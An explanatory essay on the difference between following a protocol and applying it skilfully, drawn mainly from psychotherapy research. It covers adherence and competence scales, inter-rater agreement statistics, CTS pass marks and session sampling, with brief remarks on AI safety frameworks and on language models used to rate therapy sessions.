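# Protocol adherence and skilled application in safety-critical practice

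## The difference between following a protocol and applying it well

Many occupations in which mistakes can kill or harm people use protocols, which are written procedures, manuals, checklists or policies that set out what practitioners should do. Psychotherapists have treatment manuals, surgical teams have checklists, pilots and reactor operators have procedures for normal operation and emergencies, and the companies that build the most capable AI models have published safety policies. Adherence is the extent to which practitioners carried out the prescribed actions. When an organisation has to follow the rules, this is usually called compliance. Skilled application is how well practitioners carried out those actions, including the timing and the fit to the case. Psychotherapy researchers call this competence, but the broader term suits every field.

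A therapist can follow every step of a manual and still apply it badly, as in this invented session of cognitive behavioural therapy, a treatment in which therapist and patient examine and test the patient's beliefs. The manual prescribes a mood check, an agenda, a review of the week's homework, some questioning of a belief that feeds the patient's depression, and new homework. During the mood check the patient mentions that her husband moved out on Tuesday. The therapist writes down her mood score and proposes an agenda. He goes through the homework sheet, which she filled in on Monday, before her husband left. When she starts to cry and says that nobody ever stays with her, he asks what evidence she has for that belief. The question is in the manual, and it might have helped her a week later. He finishes on time and gives her a list of pleasant activities to try, though she used to do most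 of them with her husband.

A rater checking this therapist's session for the prescribed techniques would tick every one, but a rater judging skill would score it low. *Responsiveness in psychotherapy* describes the therapist's job as choosing a treatment that fits the client's problems, a strategy that fits the client's capacity, and techniques that fit the client's current state. This therapist failed at the last of these. On the pacing item of the Beck Institute's *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS)* (2021), being inflexible about structure scores 2 out of 6.

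Adherence and competence scores seldom differ so sharply in real sessions, but they do differ. In *Cognitive processing therapy for posttraumatic stress disorder in first responders and veterans* (2025), an independent expert reviewed 21 recorded sessions of a therapy that teaches patients to question their beliefs about a trauma. The therapists had delivered 100% of the therapy's essential components, but their scores for session competence still varied, averaging 5.33 on a scale from 1 to 7 with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of a score from the average) of 1.28.

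### Adherence, competence, differentiation and integrity

Psychotherapy researchers commonly take their definitions of adherence and competence from *Testing the integrity of a psychotherapy protocol* (Waltz, Addis and colleagues, 1993), a paper on how trials should check for both. Adherence is the extent to which a therapist uses the interventions that the manual prescribes and avoids those that it forbids. Competence is the therapist's skill in delivering the treatment. To judge competence, a rater has to consider how far the therapy has got, how severe the symptoms are and how hard the particular patient is to treat. A list of techniques doesn't include that information, so a rater could complete it for the invented session without noticing that anything had gone wrong.

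Differentiation is the extent to which a treatment stays distinct from other treatments. It overlaps with adherence, which Waltz and colleagues define to include avoiding forbidden techniques. Fairburn and Cooper (2011), in *Therapist competence, therapy quality, and therapist training*, treat differentiation as part of adherence. Differentiation matters most when a trial compares two therapies. Bohus, Schmahl and colleagues (2019), in *A research programme to evaluate DBT-PTSD*, planned such a trial for women with posttraumatic stress disorder after childhood abuse. It would compare cognitive processing therapy with DBT-PTSD, a version of dialectical behaviour therapy that the team had adapted for trauma. Both treatments include work on the patient's beliefs about what happened, so a therapist who knew both could easily use techniques from one while delivering the other. The team therefore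 assigned separate therapists to each treatment. If the same therapists had delivered both, equal results might have meant either that the treatments work equally well or that the two groups had received much the same treatment.

Integrity is the umbrella term for adherence, competence and differentiation. *Treatment integrity in psychotherapy research* (Perepletchikova, Treat and Kazdin, 2007) defines it as the degree to which therapists deliver an intervention as intended. Many researchers call it fidelity instead. Usage varies enough that readers have to check what each study measured. For example, *Digital AVATAR therapy for distressing voices in psychosis* (2024) uses "treatment adherence" for the number of sessions patients attended and "fidelity" for the share of the manual's components that therapists completed.

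Raters usually establish adherence before they judge competence, mostly because they cannot judge how skilfully a therapist tested a patient's belief if she never tested one. Power, Noble and colleagues (2022), in *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes*, call some rating of adherence a necessary precondition for rating competence. The revised Cognitive Therapy Scale (*CTS R*), a widely used instrument, builds in this order. Its scores run from 0 for non-adherence to 6 for adherence with very high skill, so a therapist cannot earn points for skill on a technique that he left out.

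*Intervention Integrity in Mindfulness-Based Research* (2018) seems to contradict the idea that competence requires adherence, since it states that adherence, differentiation and competence "do not presuppose each other". But its example is a teacher who delivers the prescribed content incompetently, which everyone accepts can happen. The dispute is over whether someone can be competent without adhering, and the answer depends on which skill is being judged. If the invented therapist had put the agenda aside and spent the hour on the separation, and had done it well, he would have shown general therapeutic skill. But a rater would have had very little evidence of how well he delivers this treatment, which is the narrower skill that most competence scales exist to measure. Even if competence requires adherence, more adherence does not always bring more competence. Castonguay, Boswell and colleagues,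 in *Training implications of harmful effects*, want trainees to know that rigid adherence to techniques can itself do harm.

The line between adherence and competence also depends on how much the manual specifies. DBT-PTSD has mandatory and voluntary modules, with written if-then rules that help the therapist decide which module suits the patient. A therapist who picks the wrong module against those rules has departed from the manual. If the manual offered the modules without rules for choosing between them, the same choice would be poor judgement. A field can therefore turn some questions of competence into questions of adherence by writing more rules. There is presumably a limit, because even with a rule for patients whose husbands have just left, the therapist would still have to decide how long to stay on the subject before returning to the agenda.

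Fairburn and Cooper doubt that the distinction between adherence and competence matters outside research. They compare adherence to a surgeon's choice of the right operation and competence to performing it skilfully, and they point out that a patient gains little from "doing the right things badly" or from the wrong things done well. For routine practice, they would replace the distinction with therapy quality, meaning whether the treatment was good enough to have its expected effects. They keep therapist competence as a separate term for what a therapist is able to do, as opposed to what happened in a given course of treatment. This is hard to fault from the patient's point of view, but a supervisor can't tell from a single poor quality score whether the therapist left out half the treatment and needs to learn the manual, or delivered all of it at the wrong moments and needs coaching with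 real cases.

### What protocols are for

Protocols do several jobs, and a departure from one costs something different in each.

The most obvious use of a manual is to pass on knowledge. Fairburn and Cooper describe a shortage of experts to train the many therapists worldwide who want training; few trainees ever see a treatment carried out from beginning to end. A manual lets them learn from people they will never meet. Bohus and colleagues used cognitive processing therapy as their comparison treatment. They had its protocol translated into German and worked with Resick, who developed the therapy, to extend it from 12 core sessions to a year of treatment.

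Protocols also prevent omissions. Therapists who deliver DBT-PTSD draw up a crisis plan in the first phase, and in every session they must deal with any immediate threat to the patient's life before they turn to other goals. These steps are easy to understand, but a tired or absorbed therapist may skip them. Pilots read out checklists of steps they know by heart for the same reason.

A protocol coordinates people who share a task. In DBT-PTSD, for example, a patient and her therapist must present their plan to a team of colleagues and get the team's permission before she starts preparing for exposure, the phase in which she deliberately relives the traumatic memory. Everyone involved knows that nobody will begin exposure before that meeting.

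A protocol also makes auditing possible. The AVATAR team decided in advance that a therapist who completed 80% of a session's specified components had delivered that session with fidelity. The figure is debatable, but an outsider can check a session against it, which would be impossible if the therapist were told only to do what seemed best.

Finally, a manual lets researchers specify which treatment they tested in a trial. Waltz and colleagues treat checks on therapists as manipulation checks, which experimenters use to confirm that participants received the condition they were assigned. A trial of an undocumented therapy might show that something helped, but other clinics would have no way to repeat it.

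When an expert thinks she can improve on a protocol, whether she is wrong to deviate from it depends partly on what it is for. If it is meant to teach, she may have outgrown it, and deviating might do no harm. In a trial or a team, even a real improvement does some damage. The trial no longer tests the treatment named in its title, and colleagues can no longer predict what she will do.

### Is the protocol sound, did people follow it, and did they apply it well?

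Arguments about protocols often confuse three questions: whether the protocol would produce the intended result if carried out properly, whether people followed it, and whether they applied it well. The invented session went badly even though the therapist followed the manual, which may have been excellent. A therapist can also deliver a worthless treatment completely and skillfully.

Soundness, adherence and skill each need different evidence. Controlled comparisons help show whether a protocol is sound. Checking recordings or logs against a list helps show whether people followed it. Assessing how skillfully they applied it requires a judge who knows the work and something about the case.

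The confusion does most harm when results disappoint. Suppose a treatment succeeds in university trials and then does poorly in ordinary clinics. Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar (2019), in *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis*, describe how defenders of manualised treatments can reply that the clinics' therapists varied in adherence or competence and that the treatment itself did not fail. That may well be true, but nobody can refute it without measuring what the therapists did, and the same reply could be used to defend a useless treatment as easily as a good one. Carroll, Patterson and colleagues reviewed the idea of fidelity across many kinds of programme and concluded that researchers can understand how and why an intervention works only if they measure fidelity.

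Practitioners' results are an unreliable measure of how well they apply a protocol. Fairburn and Cooper give the example of cardiac surgeons, whose death rates differ mostly because some of them operate on more high-risk patients. Therapists are even harder to judge by results because each has far fewer cases. A good result in a single case is weak evidence that the protocol was sound or that the practitioner applied it well.

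The same three questions apply to an AI company's safety framework, its published policy for identifying and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. The framework typically names dangerous capabilities, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon, and commits the company to test for them and to strengthen its safeguards when a model reaches a stated threshold. The questions are whether those thresholds and safeguards would limit the risk, whether the company did what it promised, and whether its staff did it skilfully. A company might run every promised test on schedule but put so little effort into drawing out the model's abilities that a reassuring result is very weak evidence that the model lacks the dangerous capabilities.

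### How to read a correlation

The three questions are separate, but their answers may be related. Therapists who adhere more closely, or who work more skilfully, may have patients who recover better. Researchers usually report such links as a correlation, *r*, which runs from -1 to 1. At 1, the two measures rise together in a perfect straight line. At -1, one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises, and at 0 they have no straight-line relation. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variance, or spread, in one measure that is associated with the other.

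If *r* = 0.10, then *r*² = 0.01, so 1% of the variance in patients' improvement is associated with their therapists' adherence scores. Suppose improvement on a depression questionnaire has a standard deviation of 10 points. A patient whose therapist scored one standard deviation above the average for adherence would be predicted to improve by only one point more than the average patient. Predictions of each patient's improvement would typically be off by about 10 points without the adherence scores and 9.95 points with them.

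A correlation this small is almost useless for predicting how one patient will fare, but it may matter across a large group. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 266 of the 500 patients with the more adherent therapists would be in the half that improved more, compared with 234 of the other 500. A health service might care about that difference of 32 people if adherence caused it, but the correlation cannot establish that. Fairburn and Cooper observe that therapists find it easier to stick to the protocol with some patients than with others. The easier patients may be the ones who would have improved anyway. An *r* near zero can also mislead because it measures only the linear part of a relationship. If patients did best with moderate adherence and worse at both extremes, the upward and downward trends could cancel out.

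## How to score adherence to a protocol

Researchers have to score conversations for adherence before they can correlate adherence with recovery. In the gold standard described by Power and colleagues, more than one rater scores recorded sessions, drawn at random from each phase of the treatment, on a validated scale with a detailed scoring manual. Some of the studies they reviewed skipped parts of this procedure, for example by using a single rater, and each shortcut affects what the score means.

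### Turning the protocol into items

The designers of an adherence scale start by listing things that a rater could see or hear. Bergvall, Linde and colleagues (2024), in *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, did this for two clinics in Stockholm that treated several disorders with different protocols. They picked out the techniques that recurred in the commonly used protocols and wrote 26 items, such as setting an agenda, following up homework and challenging beliefs. Experts and lay people checked the wording. One item covered the planning of either exposure or behavioural activation, in which depressed patients schedule activities they have been avoiding. The raters had practised on three sessions, none with a depressed patient, and they coded behavioural activation inconsistently. The team had to clarify the item and rescore it for all 12 patients with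 depression.

Items look different when clients do the rating. In multisystemic therapy (MST), an intensive home-based treatment for teenagers with serious antisocial behaviour, someone other than the therapist phones the main caregiver every month with the 28 questions of the revised Therapist Adherence Measure. Lange (2018), in *From implementation to alliance*, quotes items from this questionnaire and the version it replaced:

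- "The therapist's recommendations required family members to work on our problems almost every day"
- "The therapist tried to understand how my family's problems all fit together"
- "My family was sure about the direction of treatment"

An observer with a recording could check the first of these fairly well. For the second, the observer would have to guess what the therapist was trying to do. The third is about the family's state of mind, and a family might feel sure of the direction because they like the therapist, whether or not she is following MST.

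There is no standard way to write items for an adherence measure. Schoenwald, Garland and colleagues reviewed 11 instruments in *Adherence Measurement in Treatments for Disruptive Behavior Disorders*. According to Lange, the instruments differed so much in detail, focus and scoring that the reviewers could not sort them along meaningful dimensions.

A list of required actions won't identify a therapist who does everything in the manual and then spends twenty minutes on something it forbids. Power and colleagues note that some scales have this gap, while others, such as the Collaborative Study Psychotherapy Rating Scale, also cover forbidden methods. *Frequency and change mechanisms of psychotherapy among depressed patients* describes a planned trial of cognitive behavioural and interpersonal therapy in which raters score each sampled session on 76 items, using a seven-point scale. Some items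 cover cognitive behavioural work, such as homework and evaluating the patient's beliefs, and others cover interpersonal work, such as disputes with other people and changes of role. A high score for interpersonal disputes in a cognitive behavioural session would suggest that the therapist had drifted into the other treatment.

### Yes or no, or how much

Yes/no items suit steps that a therapist either takes or doesn't, like writing a crisis plan. They work less well for techniques that a therapist can use to varying extents. A therapist who mentions homework as the patient is leaving gets the same score as one who spends ten minutes on it. Many researchers therefore rate extent. In *Linking organizational climate for evidence-based practice implementation to observed clinician behavior*, observers scored 12 techniques from 1 ("not present") to 7 ("extensively"). Coders in a Norwegian trial,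 *The modular approach to therapy for youths with anxiety, depression, trauma*, used a method between these two. They went through whole sessions in five-minute segments and coded which of 28 strategies the therapist used in each.

The rule for converting ratings into a verdict can greatly affect the result. MST caregivers answer on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "very much", but the official scoring counts only "very much" as adherence. A therapist whose caregiver answers "pretty much" to all 28 questions therefore scores zero. The pass mark is 0.61, or 61% of items with the top answer, and therapists are supposed to reach it in 80% of their cases. Of 1,875 Dutch reports that Lange analysed, 44% passed. When she scored the same reports with "pretty much" as a category of its own, 65% passed.

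### Choosing the sessions

Raters have to listen to whole sessions, so most studies score only some of them. Power and colleagues found that studies rated about 32% of sessions on average, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points, so many rated only a small fraction while others rated nearly all. It is unclear how many are enough. Southam-Gerow, Bonifay and colleagues (2020) remarked in *Generalizability and Decision Studies of a Treatment Adherence Instrument* that little was known about the sampling these scales need.

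The sample should at least cover the whole treatment. Bergvall and colleagues cite evidence that adherence fell over the course of cognitive behavioural therapy even in a controlled trial, so a sample of early sessions would overstate adherence. Their observers rated only the fifth session. They had to drop four items that didn't apply to a single session, including planning how the patient would maintain her gains, and the therapists knew that someone would assess that session for "quality". The plan in *Cognitive-behavioral therapy vs. light therapy for preventing winter depression recurrence* is better in both respects. The researchers draw a random 25% of tapes from each treatment, session number and therapist, and the raters don't know which treatment or session they are hearing.

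Random selection cannot help with sessions that nobody recorded. In Stockholm, 38 of the 130 patients whom therapists told about the study declined to take part, 18 of them because they were uncomfortable with recording. The gap was more worrying in a Dutch MST study of 5,435 families, because scores were missing most often in the cases where a supervisor would most want to know what the therapist had done. Lange had no valid adherence score for 1,145 families. Those families were more likely than the others to have stopped treatment because they weren't engaged or because the teenager had gone into a restrictive placement. At the end, 80% of their teenagers were living at home, compared with 91% of the others.

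### Training the raters

In *Therapist self-report reliability and accuracy in individual vs. conjoint systemic family therapy*, Marino, Porter and colleagues (2026) used ten raters who had never coded sessions before. For two months, the raters met twice a week to study the manual and practise. They began real coding only when their agreement reached an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.65 on 80% of the items. An ICC of 1 means that raters give each session identical scores; near 0, their scores for the same session are no more alike than their scores for different sessions. The raters kept meeting every week to catch drift, a gradual change in how they applied the definitions. Two of them scored each session, and their total scores agreed closely, with an ICC of 0.88.

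Most teams can't rate every session twice, so they double-rate a share of them. That share was 49% in the study that used the seven-point scale and 37% in the Norwegian trial. The Norwegian coders were four psychology students, a law student and a copywriter, and they still reached adequate agreement, probably in part because they did not have to judge skill. Experts may find it harder to ignore quality. The Stockholm raters, who taught advanced cognitive behavioural therapy, had to practise rating adherence separately from competence.

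### Why 91% agreement can be worthless

The simplest check on two raters is the percentage of items on which they agree, but this can be high even when they rarely agree on which items were not done. Suppose two raters judge the same 1,000 items. Each marks 950 as done, and they agree on 910. Their agreement is 91%, but only 5 of the 50 items that each marked as not done are the same.

| | Rater B: done | Rater B: not done | Total |
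|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: done | 905 | 45 | 950 |
| Rater A: not done | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

Rater A found 50 omissions, and Rater B confirmed only five of them. If each had ticked 95% of the items at random, both would have ticked 90.25% of the items (0.95 × 0.95) and both would have left 0.25% unticked (0.05 × 0.05), giving 90.5% agreement by chance alone.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most agreement beyond chance that was possible:

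kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The raters agreed on 91% of items and chance agreement was 90.5%, so kappa is (0.91 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.05, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each rater had ticked only half the items, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 91% would have given a kappa of 0.82.

Published standards don't always guard against this. In judging study quality, Collyer and colleagues accepted either a kappa of at least 0.61 or raw agreement of at least 90%. The raters in the example would fail the first test badly but pass the second. *Integrated Behavior Therapy for Exclusively Anxious Selective Mutism* reports 94.2% agreement between clinicians' own checklists and an observer. That would be strong evidence if the clinicians had often left components out, but if the clinicians and the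 observer had each ticked 97% of the components, chance alone would have produced the same figure.

Kappa can be near zero even when raters are careful. When therapists do almost everything on the list, there are so few omissions that a handful of disagreements can lower kappa sharply. If both raters tick every item, kappa is undefined, because its formula becomes zero divided by zero. More rater training won't help much when the scores barely vary, whether the list covers a therapy session or the controls at an AI company. The list's designers need to include items that practitioners sometimes miss, or have raters rate how fully each item was done, so that the scores vary more.

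Raters also tend to agree more when the items are concrete. In *Cognitive Behaviour Therapy Versus a Counselling Intervention for Anxiety in Young People*, raters scored sessions of both treatments on two scales. Kappa was 0.77 for the cognitive behavioural scale, which had items such as assigning homework, but 0.46 for the counselling scale, which had items such as reflective listening.

### Who should do the rating

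Trained observers are expensive, so clinics usually rely on therapists to report what they did. Marino and colleagues compared therapists' reports with observers' ratings for 165 sessions of family therapy at a New York clinic. The two agreed well on the total score, with an ICC of 0.76, but the ICC was only 0.31 for one technique, exploring the themes that run through a family's conflicts. Therapists also tended to overstate how much family therapy they had done when they saw one person alone. They were more accurate when several family members attended, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. These results probably overestimate how accurate self-report usually is, because the therapists had volunteered, had three hours of training on the scale, and knew that an observer could check their answers against a recording.

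Therapists' ratings of their own work can also be accurate on average but unreliable on individual items. *Assessing fidelity to family-based treatment* compared ratings by an expert, the therapists, parents and a peer. Only the expert had training in rating. The therapists agreed poorly with the expert about individual items, but their average scores did not differ significantly from the expert's, so the study suggests that self-rating may be acceptable in ordinary clinics. That may be true for tracking a clinic's average, but a supervisor who wants to tell a therapist what she left out needs accurate ratings of each item. Clear definitions might help. *A randomized trial to identify accurate and cost-effective fidelity measurement methods* planned to give therapists a definition of every item, because untrained people may misunderstand the items or not know how to judge their own behaviour.

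Scoring from records is even cheaper, but the practitioner usually writes them, so they share the weaknesses of self-report. For instance, observers have seen surgical teams skip parts of checklists that the records showed as complete.

Patients attend the whole treatment and have no professional reputation to protect, but their ratings can still be generous. In the Stockholm study, patients rated adherence as high, therapists as moderate to high, and observers as moderate. These ratings aren't fully comparable, because the observers heard one session and the others judged the full course.

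Clients also differ in how they use a scale. American caregivers gave MST therapists the top answer 75% of the time, and Dutch caregivers 52%. Lange suspected a poor translation, so she randomly assigned families to the old Dutch questionnaire or one of two revised versions. Neither revision brought the Dutch answers closer to the American ones. She thinks two other explanations are more plausible: Americans may be more willing to choose the most positive answer, and the Dutch teams had less experience with MST. If the first is right, a therapist who passes in the United States could fail in the Netherlands for the same work. Lange also found that the Dutch questionnaire measured both adherence and the working relationship between therapist and family, so a well-liked therapist may score higher for reasons unrelated to the protocol.

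For most purposes, trained observers are worth the cost, at least for scoring a sample large enough to show how inaccurate the cheaper scores are.

### What an adherence score leaves out

Coding the invented session in five-minute segments would show when the therapist asked his crying patient for evidence, but not that he asked at the wrong moment.

A higher score does not always mean that the treatment fitted the patient better. Bergvall and colleagues recognised that no therapist should try to fit every technique into one session, so for three of their four groups of items they counted only the two highest ratings. Marino and colleagues found that therapists tended to use family techniques more extensively when several relatives attended, so a low score may partly reflect how many relatives were there.

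A percentage also treats every item as equally important. On a 20-item list, a therapist who forgets to summarise the session scores 95%, and so does one who forgets the crisis plan for a suicidal patient. Researchers could weight the items differently, but they would need to know which ones help patients. Collyer and colleagues cite critics who complain that trials often fail to test a therapy's individual components.

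## How to score skill

Raters often use the Cognitive Therapy Scale (CTS) to judge how well a therapist delivers cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), including whether the therapist asked a question at the right moment. The Beck Institute publishes it as the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale.

### Eleven items, scored from 0 to 6

The rater scores each of the 11 CTS items from 0 (poor) to 6 (excellent), so totals run from 0 to 66. *A systematic review of methods for assessing competence in cognitive–behavioural therapy* (Muse and McManus, 2013) lists six items as general therapeutic skills: agenda, feedback, understanding, interpersonal effectiveness, collaboration and pacing. The other five are specific to CBT: guided discovery, focus on key thoughts or behaviours, strategy for change, application of techniques, and homework.

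Written descriptions anchor the even scores, and raters use the odd ones for sessions that fall in between. For guided discovery, in which the therapist uses questions to help the patient reach new conclusions, a therapist who mostly debates or lectures scores 0. One who relies too heavily on persuasion but stays supportive scores 2, and one who mostly works through questions scores 4. Only therapists who are especially adept at guided discovery score 6. For strategy and techniques, raters are supposed to ignore whether the patient changed. Otherwise a therapist could earn points for skill because the patient got better, and a correlation between skill and recovery would be partly circular.

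The same items can also measure adherence. In *Behavioral Nudges to Enhance Fidelity in Telehealth Sessions (BENEFITS)*, a planned study of CBT by video, coders will first note whether a component such as homework review is present, then whether it scores at least 4.

Because the CTS covers CBT in general, it can miss skill in the procedures specific to one disorder. *Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder* therefore used a different scale, with 16 items on how well therapists carried out that treatment's components. A clinic that treats many disorders would need a scale for each, and raters trained in all of them.

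### Where the pass mark of 40 came from

Trials and training programmes commonly require a CTS total of at least 40, an average of about 3.6 per item. According to Muse and McManus, researchers set this cutoff one standard deviation below the mean score of a group of CBT therapists. If those scores followed a bell curve, about 16% of the group would have failed, however skilled the group was as a whole. The cutoff therefore compares trainees with a particular group of therapists from the 1980s. Muse and McManus found no evidence that therapy becomes good enough for patients at a score of 40.

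Researchers have also applied the same mark of 40 to longer versions of the scale. On a 13-item version, 40 is only 51% of the maximum, compared with 61% on the original.

The revised scale, the CTS-R, has 12 items and a pass mark of 36 out of 72. *Cognitive therapy for depression in tuberculosis treatment* traces this standard to the Newcastle Cognitive Therapy Centre, which required an average of 3 per item. Some assessors also set a minimum score for each item. In *Mental healthcare in paediatric epilepsy clinics*, therapists needed half of the available points and at least 2 on every item.

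### Warmth and technique in one total

A therapist can reach 40 on the CTS with little skill in CBT. If she scores 5 on each of the six general items and 2 on each of the five CBT-specific items, her total is exactly 40. Her patients would have a warm, well-organised therapist who is weak at CBT, and requiring at least 2 on every item wouldn't prevent this.

Raters seldom give such uneven scores. In a factor analysis, which identifies groups of items whose scores rise and fall together, a single skill factor included all but three items and accounted for 64.8% of the variance. Muse and McManus conclude that the CTS appears to measure one thing. This could be because therapists who are good with people also tend to be good at CBT, or because raters let their overall impression of the therapist influence every item.

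Raters may not be scoring each aspect of skill independently. On a related scale for treating cocaine abuse, raters score how well the therapist carried out an intervention separately from how appropriate it was, yet the two ratings correlated above 0.90. They would be expected to diverge more often, since a well-phrased question can come at the wrong moment. Researchers could test for this by having one team rate only warmth and another only technique. Until they do, a training programme can't use a link between CTS totals and recovery to decide whether to teach warmth or technique.

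### How closely raters agree

Agreement between raters on CTS totals has ranged from almost none to almost perfect. Muse and McManus report ICCs of 0.01 to 0.08 in one study, 0.47 to 0.59 in others, and 0.83 to 0.94 in the best. The studies differed in the number, experience and training of their raters. Training helps. For the CTS-R, the correlation between raters was 0.44 without training and 0.67 with it. But a later evaluation of the CTS-R found an ICC of only 0.38, and the two totals differed by more than five points in over half of the pairs of ratings.

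Agreement between raters can also change during treatment. *Relationships Among Patients' Interpersonal Behaviors in Sessions, Therapist Competence* used a 14-item German version of the scale and reported ICCs of 0.74 at session 5 and 0.51 at session 13.

Scoring skill seems to require expertise more than scoring adherence does. Students and a copywriter coded adherence adequately in the Norwegian trial, but Muse and McManus cite research in which trained novices could not rate competence reliably. Experts also disagree with each other. Supervisors gave higher scores than independent judges did, and it is unclear who was right. A supervisor knows the patient's history, which should help her judge whether an intervention was appropriate, but she may also want her trainee to pass.

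Shorter ratings may be good enough for some uses. In *A new short version of the Cognitive Therapy Scale Revised (CTSR-4)*, Alfonsson, Karvelas and colleagues (2022) asked experienced psychotherapists to score 15-minute samples from 50 sessions on four items. Their scores agreed well with experts' earlier ratings on the full scale (ICCs of 0.71 to 0.88). If four items and 15 minutes are enough to recover most of the full score, the full score is probably a broad impression of quality. That is useful for comparing groups of therapists but not for deciding what an individual therapist should practise.

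### Real sessions, role-plays and written tests

Muse and McManus arrange methods for assessing skill by whether therapists have to know the facts, know how to use them, show the skill in a simulation, or use it in practice.

Only real sessions test the last of these, but almost nothing is constant from one session to another. One therapist may have a motivated patient with a simple phobia, while another has a patient who arrives late and disputes every suggestion. Therapists also often choose which recordings to submit, so an assessor may be hearing their best work.

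A role-play gives every therapist the same patient. In the Stockholm study, Bergvall and colleagues trained four psychology students to play a patient with panic disorder and depression, using scripted responses to things therapists might say. Each of the 29 therapists read the same background notes and conducted a 45-minute session as if it were the fourth of the treatment. They averaged 40.5 on the CTS-R, and 22 passed. The more experienced therapists scored no higher, and if anything lower, but with so few therapists that could easily be chance.

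Role-plays make comparisons fairer, but they leave out much of what makes therapy hard. The actor has no illness to recover from, and no relationship builds up over months. The therapist also knows she is being assessed, so the role-play shows what she can do more than what she usually does. With only one case, an assessor can't tell whether she would have done as well with an angry or suicidal patient. In Stockholm, role-play scores were not associated with how much the therapists' real patients improved.

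Vignettes are easier still to standardise. In the Video Assessment Task, therapists watch a session with a patient who has panic disorder and then write down the symptoms, the problem and the techniques they would use. Two markers can agree almost perfectly on the answers, with correlations of 0.94 to 1.0 in a sample of 19. But therapists have time to think and nobody interrupts them, so those who write good answers may still apply the techniques clumsily in a real session.

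Even so, written tests may have some use. Muse and McManus describe a conference presentation in which therapists who did better on a multiple-choice quiz had patients with less depression after treatment (*r* = −0.38). The link was weaker for essays (*r* = −0.18) and not significant for case reports, in which therapists write up their own treatment of a patient. A quiz is unlikely to capture skill better than a case report. Case reports may have shown no significant link because marking them is so unreliable. Measurement error accounted for between half and four-fifths of the variation in their scores.

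Timothy Anderson and colleagues developed the Facilitative Interpersonal Skills task to test how therapists handle difficult clients. Therapists watch short videos of actors playing clients who are, for example, hostile or withdrawn, and reply aloud as if the client were in the room. Raters score the replies for qualities such as warmth, empathy, persuasiveness and the ability to repair a strained relationship. Every therapist responds to the same videos, but the client in the video can't react to the reply. The task also doesn't test whether the therapist can deliver any particular treatment.

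The task has nevertheless predicted results with real clients. *Therapist Effects* (Anderson, Ogles and colleagues, 2009) studied 25 therapists who had seen 1,141 clients at a university counselling centre. Clients improved more with therapists who scored higher on the task, while therapists' own ratings of their social skills did not predict improvement. *A Prospective Study of Therapist Facilitative Interpersonal Skills* (Anderson, McClintock and colleagues, 2016) tested 44 trainees in the first weeks of their course. Their scores predicted how well their clients did more than a year later, though mainly in short treatments. These trainees had barely started learning a protocol, so the task probably measures something people bring to training. The evidence is weaker than the number of clients suggests, because a study of differences between therapists depends heavily on how many therapists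 it includes, and 25 is a small sample.

### Why one tape is not enough

Raters can agree perfectly about a session and still misjudge the therapist, because the session may not be typical of her work. The reliability of scores as a measure of therapists is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between therapists. The rest comes from differences between patients, days and raters.

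Suppose one session has a reliability of 0.30. Then 30% of the variance comes from differences between therapists and 70% is noise. Averaging four sessions leaves the 0.30 alone but divides the noise by four, to 0.175. The reliability of the average is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.175), or 0.63. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same answer for any number of sessions *k* and any single-session reliability *r*:

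reliability of the average = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With ten sessions, this is 3.0 / 3.7, or 0.81.

Ratings of real CBT sessions may be even less reliable than this. In studies that Muse and McManus review, estimates of the number of sessions needed to judge one therapist reliably range from 15 to 30. If the target reliability was 0.80, which is common, the formula implies that a rating of a single session has a reliability of only about 0.12 to 0.21. At two hours per rating, 15 sessions would take an assessor 30 hours.

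Certification often rests on much less evidence. In *Relationships between clinician-level attributes and fidelity-consistent and fidelity-inconsistent modifications*, clinicians completed their CBT training by scoring at least 40 on one recorded session with a client. The raters had an ICC of 0.61 on 15 sessions they all scored, and they agreed on 93% of pass-or-fail decisions. This agreement is reassuring about the raters, but it doesn't show whether the same clinician would have passed with a different client.

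Suppose CTS totals have a standard deviation of 8 points and one session has a reliability of 0.30. The noise in a single score then has a standard deviation of about 6.7 points. A therapist whose long-run average is 44 would fail on about 27% of her tapes, and one whose average is 36 would pass on about 27% of his. If the second therapist could submit up to three tapes and needed only one to pass, his chance of certification would be about 62%. Averaging ten tapes for each therapist would reduce the chance of a wrong decision to about 3%.

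The formula assumes that the noise is independent from one session to the next. Ten tapes of the same cooperative patient would violate that assumption, because the patient would make the therapist look more skilled every time. Adding raters to a single tape doesn't solve the problem either, because they would all hear the same unusual session.

One tape is good for feedback and can expose a therapist who is far below the standard. For certification, programmes should ask for several tapes from different patients, chosen by the assessor. If they can't do this for everyone, they could ask for more tapes only from therapists who score near the pass mark. That would still be many therapists, since in one study of trainees the pass mark was within the margin of error for more than 90% of the scores.

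### Language models as raters

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, could make it affordable to score every session. In 2026, several teams reported how closely these scores match human scores.

*Scaling Therapy Supervision* (Pillai, Roach and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of real CBT sessions with people who had psychosis or related conditions. Its scale, a version of the CTS for psychosis, splits skill into 60 yes-or-no items and gives credit for appropriate omissions. Two expert supervisors agreed at a kappa of 0.71. The team's preferred model, which had to extract evidence from the transcript before scoring each item, agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.46. That figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers used the same 30 sessions to choose the best of many set-ups and to report its accuracy.

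They also ran the model on 102 sessions from a trial in which one therapist delivered both CBT and supportive conversation. The model scored the CBT sessions significantly higher on four of five CBT skills. The exception was guided discovery, arguably the hardest of the five to do well. This comparison mostly tests differentiation, and a model could distinguish CBT from supportive conversation without being able to tell good CBT from bad.

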